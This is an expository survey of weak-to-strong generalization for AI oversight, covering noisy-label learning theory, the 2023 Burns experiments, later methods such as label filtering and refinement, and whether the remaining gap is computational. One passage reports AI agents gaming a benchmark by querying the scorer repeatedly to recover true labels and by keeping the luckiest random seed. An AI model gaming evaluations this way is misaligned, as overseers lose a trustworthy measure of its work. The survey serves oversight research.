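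A learner can't assume that its inputs are this convenient, so testable learning lets the algorithm reject a data set. If the algorithm accepts, its output must be nearly optimal even if the assumptions about the inputs and the noise are false. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* gives such an algorithm for boundaries in any position.

### How closely do these models match a real supervisor?

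Real supervisors make systematic errors, which generally makes the problem harder. If a reviewer always approves tidy code with a certain kind of bug, her error rate on those programs is 100 percent, but Massart noise requires a rate below one half on every input. A supervisor who always gives the same answer to the same input therefore satisfies the Massart condition only if she never makes a mistake. Asking her again doesn't help, whereas under Massart noise a majority vote over independent repeated labels would reveal the truth. The small language models that Burns and colleagues used as supervisors are close to this kind of supervisor, because a model with fixed weights produces the same label probabilities every time, so weak-to-strong experiments resemble agnostic learning more than they resemble the milder models.

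An exception is when the errors depend on details the student doesn't see. If the reviewer is less careful late in the day and the student sees only the code, her mistakes look random to the student, so the results for random or Massart noise could apply.

The agnostic lower bounds also cover far stranger errors than people are likely to make. A habit of approving tidy code is a simple pattern that a learner with some trusted labels could detect and correct for. Without trusted labels, the learner may be unable to tell whether approval reflects tidiness or correctness. So whether systematic errors are easier or harder to handle than random ones depends partly on whether the company can get some trusted labels.

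Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, studied this combination of many weak labels and a few strong ones. Their method first learns a representation of the inputs from the weak labels, then uses it to learn the real task from the strong ones. If there are n strong labels and the number of weak labels grows at least as fast as n², then in favorable cases the excess error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. With 1,000 strong labels and a million weak ones, the excess error would be of order 0.001 instead of 0.03. The analysis assumes that one representation suits both tasks and that the learner can find the best-fitting predictor. It covers how many labels are needed, and doesn't show that the computation is always feasible.

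The rules that matter in oversight are also more complicated than a weighted sum of known measurements. This makes the worst case at least as hard, because any class of rules that includes the linear ones also includes all of their hard cases.

Starting from a pretrained student has the opposite effect, because pretraining can drastically reduce the number of rules worth considering. If earlier training had narrowed the 1,000-bit parity problem to a million candidate rules that included the right one, the student would need about 40 noisy labels, plus some margin, by the calculation above, and a computer could check every candidate almost instantly.

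## When does a strong student outperform its weak supervisor?

A strong student outperforms its weak supervisor when something stops it from copying the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers have seen this in language models since 2023, and theorists have proved that it can happen in simpler models for several reasons. Nearly all the limits they have proved apply to one training procedure, and none covers all efficient algorithms, so a better procedure might get past them.

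### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of two-choice language questions, chess puzzles with a best move to find, and reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer). The reward modelling data came from the training of ChatGPT.

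| Task | Performance gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's own confident answers, which raised the score from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
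| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

No remedy worked on every task. The chain of models brought only small gains on the language questions and none on reward modelling, and the confidence method made smaller students slightly worse. The poor result on reward modelling matters most for oversight, because a reward model steers a chat assistant in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues left the reason for this result an open question.

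Students copied their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true reward modelling labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the peak would have added about 5 points to the performance gap recovered on reward modelling and 15 on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the true labels. With unlimited data, plain training should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, which would recover none of the gap.

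Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting another model's errors from limited data. Imitation could be a bigger problem with human supervisors than it was in these experiments, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes.

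### Newer measurements

The AI agents that recovered 97 percent of the gap on chat preferences were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Wen and colleagues ran them for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. One of the agents' methods recovered 93 percent of the gap. It searched the student's activations for a direction that separated better replies from worse ones and gave more weight to training examples where this direction agreed with the weak label. It then adjusted the student until its preference stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.

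The agents also found ways to game the test. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so some worked out true labels by changing one answer at a time. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but because feedback was unlimited, the true labels still helped the agents choose their methods.

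Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on checking mathematics and 47 percent on checking code. The second-best recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences about chat helpfulness and Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences poorly, because they only asked it to choose A or B without reasoning.

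Another approach is to discard unreliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels was right. They then trained the student only on the labels the network rated most reliable. Training the network requires correct labels, but these can come from a related dataset, such as a different set of multiple-choice questions.

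On five sets of general-knowledge questions, the supervisor was right 52.6 percent of the time, and a student with 14 billion parameters was right 79.4 percent of the time before any training on the task. Plain training on weak labels raised the student's accuracy to 86.0 percent, training on filtered labels to 87.1 percent, and training on the same number of correct labels to 87.0 percent. By Burns and colleagues' formula, plain training recovers 97 percent of the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels, but the untrained student already recovers 78 percent. To avoid counting what the student could do before training, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's accuracy. By that measure, plain training recovers 87 percent of the gap and filtering about 101 percent.

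Students can also surpass their supervisors on reasoning tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained on mathematics with a smaller expert's help improved from 38.9 to 56.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The expert scored 51.8 percent, so it was weaker than the student only in size when training began.

These successes mostly involve small models or tasks with a definite right answer. The two most discouraging results were about 10 percent recovered in 2023 and no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Both came from data about which chatbot replies people prefer, and both involved models or data that companies use for real products.

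### Errors the student cannot represent

Charikar and colleagues proved that a student outperforms its supervisor if it cannot reproduce part of the supervisor's error. In their model, pretraining gives the student a representation, a fixed way of turning each input into a list of numbers. Further training changes only how the student combines those numbers into a prediction. The set of possible predictors is convex, meaning that any blend of two predictors in the set also belongs to it. The set of all weighted sums of the numbers is one example.

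Error here means the average squared difference between two predictors. The student picks the available predictor closest to the supervisor's labels, and the remaining difference is its misfit. If the truth is among the available predictors, then

supervisor's error ≥ student's error + misfit

The proof uses a triangle whose corners are the supervisor, the student and the truth, with squared distances as errors. If the angle at the student's corner were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student toward the truth would land closer to the supervisor. Convexity keeps this step inside the set, but the student is already the point in the set closest to the supervisor, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. For unrestricted weighted sums, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

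If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is therefore at most 0.18. A company can measure the misfit without any correct labels, so in principle it can predict how much the student will improve. But the prediction assumes that one of the predictors available to the student is exactly correct. If the best one has an error of 0.01, the guarantee weakens by something on the order of √0.01 = 0.1, which could cancel most of the 0.12 gain.

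The guaranteed gain is zero if the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly. In that case, fitting the supervisor's labels as closely as possible won't extract any further signal they may contain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a matching limit for classification, in which the student's gain is at most a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. Counting mistakes gives a simpler limit. A student that agrees with its supervisor on 95 percent of inputs can be at most 5 percentage points more accurate.

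Training on weak labels penalizes this disagreement, so the objective itself limits the improvement. The same problem affects newer methods for reasoning models. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that when a student learns to match a distribution defined by its supervisor, the best solution is the supervisor itself or something derived from it. The paper's method rescales the student's updates based on how the weak model changed during its own training, so the student doesn't have to match the weak model.

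### Errors that conflict with nearby inputs

A supervisor's error can also be hard for the student to copy because it contradicts correct labels on similar inputs. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a crude supervisor for film reviews or similar texts. It labels any text containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled.

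A student that only looks at which words occur can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else. It then matches every weak label and learns nothing more. A student built on a pretrained model of sentence meaning does better, because the model represents "an incredible waste of time" as similar to "a horrible waste of time". The supervisor labels the second phrase correctly, and the student has difficulty giving the two phrases opposite labels.

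Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 texts and gets 100 wrong, and the student must give each wrongly labeled text the same answer as two correctly labeled neighbors. Copying a mistake causes two disagreements with the weak labels, while correcting it causes only one, so the student that fits the weak labels best corrects all 100 mistakes. If the mistakes were clustered so that each correctly labeled text had two wrongly labeled neighbors, the best-fitting student would copy the mistakes and get the correctly labeled texts wrong too.

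Lang and colleagues call the general condition expansion. It requires that large groups of wrongly labeled inputs have enough correctly labeled neighbors. A similar condition explains how the student can learn to judge texts that the supervisor left unlabeled. The student only has to treat most neighbors alike. Researchers can test for expansion on a finite sample.

Unlike the models of random label noise, this theory allows a supervisor that always makes the same mistake on the same input. The bounds apply to any student that fits the weak labels well and treats neighboring inputs consistently, regardless of how it was found. But finding the student that disagrees least with the weak labels can be computationally hard, as the results on arbitrary label errors showed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an efficient algorithm will find a good student. A student that violates the theorem's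 conditions may also still succeed.

### Labels that look like guesses

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) showed that a student can approach perfect accuracy even when its supervisor's accuracy approaches 50 percent on questions with two possible answers. The supervisor learns from n correct labels, then labels n^u new inputs, where u is greater than 1. With n = 1,000 and u = 1.5, it would label about 32,000 inputs.

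The supervisor's rule is a weighted sum of many features. One of them determines the true answer, but its contribution is too small to stand out from the combined effect of the others. The student's representation makes this true feature more prominent. Its training procedure finds the smallest weights that fit every weak label exactly, and a prominent feature needs less weight to have the same effect, so the true feature gets a larger share of the student's rule. The student also fits the supervisor's errors, but it does so through tiny weights on a huge number of other features. These weights have little effect on new inputs, a phenomenon called benign overfitting.

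With too few weak labels, the student guesses at random too. But many nearly random labels can be more useful than a few correct ones. In some versions of the model, the same student would fail if it learned directly from the n correct labels, and principal component analysis couldn't find the true feature from the unlabeled inputs.

Wu and Sahai proved failure only for this procedure, so another algorithm might succeed with fewer weak labels. Their result also depends on the student having a better representation than the supervisor. It doesn't mean more weak labels always help.

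In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) removed that advantage. Their supervisor and student use the same features and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their labels exactly. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but only if the number of weak labels is in the right range. With few labels, the smallest weights that fit them can vary in only a few directions, so the student misses part of the supervisor's rule, which helps if that part is mostly error. The student also misses the true rule if there are too few labels, and learns the supervisor's errors if there are too many. Depending on the noise and the spread of the data, the right range can split into two intervals.

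When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the supervisor, they found two regimes. If labels were scarcer than features, adding too many labels eliminated the student's advantage over the supervisor. If features were scarcer, the student needed enough of them to beat the supervisor, and once it had them, extra labels helped. They compare this with an earlier large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which more labels from a weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage. The thresholds in the theory apply only to this kind of regression, so they can't be used to choose the number of weak labels for a language model.

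### Stopping early

Stopping training before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors has a similar effect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the final weights. The student differs from the supervisor only in having many more units. The supervisor learns as well as its small size allows, and the student then learns from the supervisor's labels by gradient descent.

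Gradient descent learns some patterns in the labels quickly and others slowly. In this model, the truth consists of patterns that the student learns quickly, and most of the supervisor's error is spread over slow ones. A student that stops training at the right time has therefore learned most of the truth and little of the error. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with the same error as its supervisor.

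For networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, Medvedev and colleagues showed that the student's error can shrink to about the 1.49th power of the supervisor's. For a simpler linear network, they obtained the square. They also proved that no choice of when to stop training the student can do better than the square, up to a constant factor. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, a supervisor error of 0.1 becomes a student error of about 0.03 with the first exponent and about 0.01 with the second.

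We can see where the square comes from when the truth is a single pattern. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 outputs that pattern at 90 percent of its true size, plus some spurious patterns. The missing tenth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error, and the spurious patterns contribute the other 0.09. Early stopping can filter out the spurious patterns, but it can't restore the missing tenth, because the student starts at zero and never goes beyond the supervisor's output. A learner given the pattern's true size could scale it back up, so the limit comes from this training procedure rather than from a lack of information in the labels.

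*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) showed that in ReLU networks, too, the student's error can be about the square of the supervisor's. The proof assumes that the random features affect the errors as numbers drawn from a bell curve would, and simulations support this assumption. Suppose each input has 100 numbers and the correct output is a purely quadratic function of them. Up to constant factors, a supervisor with 100,000 units would have an error of about 0.1, and a student that stopped training at the right time would have an error of about 0.01. With fewer than about 10,000 units, the supervisor would learn very little, and the student could not make up for that.

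The right time to stop training is harder to find when the truth mixes simple and complicated patterns. By the time the student has learned the complicated ones, it may already have learned errors that stopping earlier would have avoided. Oliveira and Paquette give examples in which the student still improves but doesn't reach the square. The right time also depends on the truth, which the student doesn't know. In Burns and colleagues' language experiments, using the true labels to choose when to stop recovered 10 points more of the gap than using the weak labels.

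*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a related result for a student that learns its own features. It models images with easy clues, such as a dog's face, and hard clues, such as its tail. The linear supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it does no better than chance on images with only hard ones. But many images contain both, and the supervisor labels these correctly because of the face. The student can learn from them to recognize a dog by its tail.

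With plenty of data, this student reaches almost perfect accuracy on new images while still disagreeing with many of the weak labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training it until it fitted all of them, its accuracy fell almost to the supervisor's level. With less data, the student may memorize irrelevant background instead. Whether that does harm depends on the number of examples and the strength of the clues. All these limits concern gradient descent on the weak labels.

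### Choosing a supervisor without correct labels

If a student filters out some errors, the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026) made this precise in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that fit weighted sums by least squares. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose one reviewer has a squared error of 1, all of it from a preference for tidy code that the student can detect. Another has a squared error of 5, but 4.8 of that comes from her mood, which the student can't see. If the student can represent the truth, its error will be 1 with the first reviewer and 0.2 with the second.

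A company would need to know which errors the student will inherit, and the weak labels may not contain that information. Li and Cai prove this with a small example in their November 2026 paper. Each input contains three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v and another answers −2u + z − v. The true answer is either ½u + v or −½u − v.

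If the truth is ½u + v, the first supervisor's error is 3.25 and a student trained on its labels has an error of 4.25, so the student does worse than its supervisor. If the truth is −(½u + v), the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student does better. For the second supervisor, the two cases are reversed. The inputs and both supervisors' labels are identical in the two cases, so no procedure can determine from them which supervisor the student would improve on, even with unlimited data and computing time.

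Unlike the other results, this one limits what the data determine, so it isn't a computational gap. In this example, a single correct label would be enough to tell which of the two possible truths holds, because they have opposite signs on every input.

In general, correct labels are noisy and a company needs more of them. Li and Cai proved upper and lower bounds on how many it takes to choose the best mix of supervisors, and in the worst case no procedure can use fewer than the lower bound. The number needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students can't be resolved from the weak labels. With five supervisors there are at most four such differences, even if the student's representation has thousands of dimensions.

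## What separates practical weak-to-strong methods from an ideal one?

Practical methods train a student to fit its supervisor's labels, whereas an ideal student would infer what truth would have led the supervisor to give those labels. Researchers have proved that practical methods fall short of this ideal in simplified models, but nobody seems to have proved that any of the shortfall is due to computational hardness.

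### What would an ideal student do?

One candidate for the ideal is a Bayesian learner with unlimited computing time. It gives each hypothesis about the labels a prior probability, updates on every label it sees, and predicts the next one. But if one of its hypotheses accurately describes the supervisor, it will eventually predict the supervisor's labels perfectly, including the mistakes. The Alignment Forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), which shares its title with Burns and colleagues' paper, examines when this happens.

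In the post's example, a weak model is undecided between the theory that a coin always lands heads and the theory that it always lands tails. Someone asks the model for one flip at a time, so the training data look like HTTHT. A strong student may have both theories, and many more that the weak model lacks, but no theory of a fair coin, in which case it can't imitate the data exactly. A commenter objected that neither theory allows a mixed sequence. The post's author agreed that the example was confusing and offered another, in which 90 percent of the weak model's samples are aligned and 10 percent are misaligned. A student whose only hypotheses are "aligned" and "misaligned" settles on "aligned" because it fits best.

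That student does well only because its hypotheses are limited. Suppose "aligned" and "misaligned" each allow for 1 percent exceptions, and the student sees 100 samples, 10 of them misaligned. These samples are about 10^160 times more likely under "aligned" than under "misaligned". But they are about two million times more likely under a third hypothesis, "aligned 90 percent of the time", than under "aligned". A student that started with odds of a million to one against the third hypothesis would prefer it after seeing the samples, and would learn to misbehave a tenth of the time.

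The post suggests treating each weak label as soft evidence, which shifts the odds without settling the answer, and capping the total influence of all the weak labels. The cap keeps the student from learning to mimic the supervisor perfectly. Choosing the cap still requires a judgment about how reliable the supervisor is.

A better definition of the ideal asks the student about the truth instead of the next label. By Bayes' rule,

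probability of a possible truth, given the labels ∝ its prior probability × probability that the supervisor would give these labels if it were true

The ideal student has unlimited time to compute the answer with the lowest expected error. It needs a prior on the truth and a model of how the supervisor errs. If both are right, no method can achieve a lower expected error from the same evidence.

Suppose the student assigns a tidy program an 80 percent chance of being faulty, and the code reviewer then approves it. If she approves 60 percent of faulty tidy programs and 90 percent of sound ones, her approval lowers the chance of a fault only to 73 percent. If the student wrongly used an approval rate of 10 percent for the faulty ones, it would estimate that chance at 31 percent. A student asked to predict her mark in advance should answer "approve", because approval has a probability of 66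 percent, even though the program is probably faulty.

One of the methods that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found comes close to this recipe. It takes the strong model's predictions as the prior and estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction matches the supervisor's label. It then combines the two by Bayes' rule, trains the student on the result, and repeats the process with the student's improved predictions. Wen and colleagues report that this method recovered 78 percent of the performance gap on chat preferences, but it brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

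### Concepts the strong model already has

In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) give the strong student model a specific prior by treating it as a mixture of latent concepts, which are different ways of answering that it learned in pretraining. For each question, the model picks a concept at random and answers accordingly. The goal is a model that always uses one particular concept, which the weak supervisor already uses, but badly.

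In the running example, the concept to be learned is talking like a pirate. A small model was told to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in a convincing pirate voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should learn the voice from such labels, but not the factual errors.

In the mathematical version, each concept is a list of weights that turns a question's measurements into an answer. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward the weak labels, while a second force keeps it near its starting point. With plenty of data, the student ends up at a weighted average of the supervisor's weights and its own original average over all its concepts. Both have errors, and these don't point in opposite directions, so no weighting cancels them.

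For example, suppose there are four equally likely concepts, represented by arrows of length 1 at right angles to each other. The supervisor's arrow also has length 1. It overlaps with the correct concept by 0.8, and the rest of it is perpendicular to all four concepts. The squared error is then 0.75 for the untouched strong model, 0.40 for the supervisor, and 0.33 for the best possible weighted average of the two. The student beats its supervisor, but additional labels can't reduce its error further.

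Somerstep and colleagues instead refine the labels first. They put some weakly labeled examples in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the other training questions itself, and fine-tune it on the new answers. The examples influence which concept the strong model uses, but the content of each answer comes from the model itself. In their experiment, the refined answer kept the pirate voice and named Paul Newman.

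They proved that the student's error is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary error from learning from a limited number of refined labels. The second comes from using the wrong concept, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. With four concepts as above and a noise variance of 1 in the answers, adding about 130 examples divides the second term by ten. The proof assumes that the strong model infers the concept exactly by Bayes' rule and that the supervisor's errors never resemble a different concept, because such errors could lead the strong model to infer the wrong one.

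Somerstep and colleagues tested refinement on GPT-4o-mini, using pirate-style labels from Llama 2 7B. A judge model scored the content and style of answers to 100 questions about common misconceptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table compares refinement with two methods adapted from Burns and colleagues.

| Training method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Chain of models (Llama 2, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4o-mini) | 3.79 | 8.42 |
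| Weak answers mixed with the student's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The chain learned the style but also picked up the supervisor's gaps in knowledge. Mixing in the student's own answers preserved factual accuracy but lost most of the style. Refinement did well on both style and accuracy here, but its style score was only 5.70 with labels from another small model, Falcon 7B. On mathematics problems, training GPT-3.5 directly on weak labels often made it worse, while training it on refined labels improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either.

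### The error that refinement leaves

Refinement has limits too. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, compared three procedures in a broader version of the same model, in which the target may itself be a mixture of concepts:

- **Weak training** fits the strong model to the weak labels while keeping it close to its own earlier answers.
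- **Label refinement** has the strong model rewrite the labels before it trains on them.
- **The oracle** works out the concepts and their proportions separately, then combines them.

Weak training converges to a blend of two biased sources, so its error persists even with unlimited data unless the two biases cancel. Refinement has a different problem because the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from the weak examples. For example, if the target always uses concept A but the strong model answers from concept B 10 percent of the time, a tenth of the refined labels will come from the wrong concept, however many labels researchers collect.

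The 2024 theorem implies that a longer prompt would reduce this misreading when the target is a single concept, but it may not help when the target is a mixture. Suppose the right behavior uses A for 70 percent of questions and B for 30 percent. If the strong model treats all the examples in its prompt as sharing one concept, a long prompt will typically lead it to use A every time.

The oracle avoids both problems. It first fits a mixture model to the strong model's own answers to find the concepts in their accurate form. It then fits another to the weak labels to find how often the target uses each concept. Finally, it matches each weak concept to the most similar strong one and builds a predictor from the strong model's concepts and the target's proportions. The supervisor's labels therefore determine only the proportions, so her factual errors don't affect the final predictor.

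Somerstep and colleagues proved that the oracle's error goes to zero as both data sets grow, provided that the data determine the mixture and each weak concept is closer to its own strong counterpart than to any other. The guaranteed convergence can be very slow. In the version with weighted sums, halving the error bound takes about 256 times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors. They describe the oracle as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Running it as written would require knowing the mathematical form of every concept in a language model and finding the best-fitting mixture of them.

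A simplified version was tested on a task with only two personas. It clustered the strong model's answers with K-means++, a standard fast algorithm, picked the cluster most similar to the weak labels, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The fine-tuned model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Training on the weak labels reduced accuracy, and refinement only partly transferred the persona.

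A separate experiment on school mathematics problems used the word "oracle" differently. GPT-4o wrote the training answers for GPT-3.5, and the resulting student did better than one trained on refined labels. But GPT-4o's answers gave that student evidence the other students never had, as correct labels do for a model trained to measure the strong ceiling.

### Is the remaining gap computational?

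To find what separates practical methods from an ideal one, researchers have to compare methods that use the same evidence, including the same access to the strong model. If an efficient method does better than refinement, the difference between them is a method gap. To show a computational gap, researchers need an argument that every efficient method falls short of the ideal, such as a reduction from a problem they believe is hard. A lower bound for a large class of algorithms would be weaker evidence.

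Failing to find a better method does not show that none exists. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained an 8-billion-parameter student on labels from a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 informative datasets. The group also tried new training objectives, discarding suspicious labels, and training fresh students on an earlier student's labels, but none of these changes consistently helped. The group suggested that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. That could be right, but Wen and colleagues might have said the same about their chat data when their best hand-tuned method recovered only 23 percent of the gap.

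The theorems about weak training and refinement don't show a computational gap either. The errors they describe would remain even with unlimited computing power, because they come from what the two procedures are designed to compute. The abstract of Somerstep and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions "computationally intractable oracle methods", but the paper doesn't prove that any problem is computationally hard. In the persona experiment, a fast clustering algorithm outperformed refinement, so at least that part of the shortfall was a method gap.

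The oracle's computationally demanding step is fitting the mixtures, and its difficulty depends on the number of concepts. For mixtures of linear regressions with normally distributed inputs, *Learning Mixtures of Linear Regressions with Nearly Optimal Complexity* (2018) gives an algorithm that runs in time nearly proportional to the amount of data when there are few components. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of components, k. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Regressions in Subexponential Time via Fourier Moments* (Chen, Li and Song, 2019) reduced the exponent to roughly √k, and *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2020) improved on that. So an efficient algorithm can carry out this step when there are few concepts and the inputs are normally distributed.

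Other mixtures do have apparent gaps. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun, 2023) shows that when the components give yes-or-no answers, the complexity for statistical query algorithms is the number of measurements raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of the number of components. Separating two sparse concepts seems to have the same kind of gap as sparse PCA. If each concept involves k measurements, about k examples are enough in principle, up to logarithms, but known efficient methods need about k². *Curse of Heterogeneity* (2018) gives evidence for such a gap from a generalized statistical query model, and Brennan and Bresler derived it by a reduction.

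These results concern one step of one procedure. A student might reach the same answer without fitting a mixture, for example by prompting the strong model to answer in a given persona. A proof that the gap is computational would have to cover every efficient way of using the weak labels and the strong model together.

A lower bound can also stop applying when a student has additional evidence. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that has to find one hidden direction among d dimensions. Pretraining has already narrowed the search to a smaller space of s dimensions, and the student mostly queries the weak model on inputs from that space. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, it needs about 1,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner without that prior knowledge needs about 10,000 examples, even with unlimited computing time.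 For algorithms that can use the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input, the lower bound is about 100 million examples in a typical case. The first limit doesn't apply to the student because it has knowledge from pretraining. The student is also outside the restricted class of algorithms because it transforms the weak model's outputs before training on them.

Awano and Suzuki's student model still needs more than the minimum of about s = 100 queries. They attribute the excess to the few queries that fall outside the smaller space, so the excess isn't evidence of a computational gap.

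### How a proof might go

A proof could embed the noisy parity problem in the choice of concept. The concepts would be all the parity rules on 1,000 bits, and the strong model could apply any of them once it knew which bits count. The supervisor would be a small program with one rule built in that gives the wrong label 10 percent of the time. As calculated earlier, about 1,900 labels plus a margin are enough to determine the rule, so the ideal student would answer new questions almost perfectly.

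Now suppose an efficient student did the same. Anyone could use it to detect noisy parity:

1. Take a set of examples whose labels either follow a hidden parity rule with 10 percent errors or are pure coin tosses.
2. Give most of them to the student as if a weak supervisor had labeled them, together with the pretrained model.
3. Compare the student's predictions with the labels held back. They will agree about 90 percent of the time if there is a hidden rule, and about half the time if there isn't.

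If noisy parity is hard, no efficient student can do this, and the gap between the ideal student and every efficient one is computational. The supervisor's errors needn't be random, because standard cryptographic tools allow a small program to make the same mistakes every time in a pattern that looks random to any efficient observer.

This construction also shows how much computation the 2024 theorem implicitly assumes. If a strong model could update on parity rules exactly by Bayes' rule, a few thousand examples in its prompt would be enough to identify the right rule, but the model would then be solving noisy parity as it read the prompt. With four concepts, exact updating takes almost no computation.

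A second version could use Massart noise. The concept would be a linear rule over the strong model's internal features, and the supervisor would err on an unknown tenth of the inputs, as in the earlier example where the optimal error was 3 percent and the efficient guarantee was 30 percent. The proof would have the same limits as the known lower bounds. It would need awkward input distributions, and it would cover only statistical query students unless it relied on a cryptographic assumption.

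Both versions assume that the pretrained model carries almost no information about which concept is the target. In the parity version, step 2 gives the student a pretrained model without using the hidden rule, so it must be possible to produce that model before the rule is chosen. The argument would fail if the model gave a strong hint about the rule. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, which introduced the Blum, Kalai and Wasserman algorithm, shows that noisy parity becomes easy if the learner knows that only the first (log n)(log log n) or so bits can matter, which is about 33 out of 1,000.

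Pretraining can take far more computation than the student's later training, so the proof should allow for a model that no efficient algorithm could have produced. Theorists represent such a model as advice, a file of limited length that may contain the result of any computation but doesn't depend on the hidden rule. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* assumes that noisy parity stays hard even with such advice, and reports that there is no natural learning problem in which advice is known to help in the long run. Its assumption is for labels that are almost completely random, so a proof for labels with 10 percent errors would need its own version of the assumption.

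The advice might also depend on the questions, since a company could ask its supervisor to label problems that the strong model had already seen in pretraining. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) assumes that noisy parity remains hard in this case if a fixed share of the labels is wrong. It can become easy when errors are rarer. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) describes an algorithm that, after unlimited work on the questions alone, can handle error rates of order (log n)²/n, which is around 0.04 percent, up to a constant, when n is a million. If a proof lets the student know the questions in advance, it therefore has to assume a supervisor who errs more often than that.

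## Does pretraining remove the hardness?

Pretraining can remove the hardness if the student already has the right concept, because the labels then only need to identify which concept is meant. In the hard problems described so far, the learner must search an enormous space for an unfamiliar rule. A model that learned to distinguish secure from insecure code while predicting text has already done that search. Somerstep and colleagues' latent concepts are one version of this idea.

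### Choosing from a list

Suppose a student has a million candidate features that each classify programs as sound or faulty. One is always right, and each of the others is right half the time. The reviewer's labels are wrong at random 40 percent of the time. The correct feature matches 60 percent of her labels, and each of the others matches 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50 percent.

The student can score every feature by the share of labels it matches and keep the best one. This can go wrong only if some score is off by at least 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that with n labels this happens to any one feature with probability at most 2e^(−2n × 0.05²). For a million features the total probability is at most a million times larger, so 99 percent confidence requires

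2,000,000 × e^(−0.005n) ≤ 0.01

This gives about 3,800 labels. The search goes through the list once and makes 3.8 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Unlimited compute wouldn't help much. Each label provides only about 0.029 bits of information, and identifying one feature in a million takes about 20 bits, so every method needs at least about 690 labels. The simple method needs no more than six times that many.

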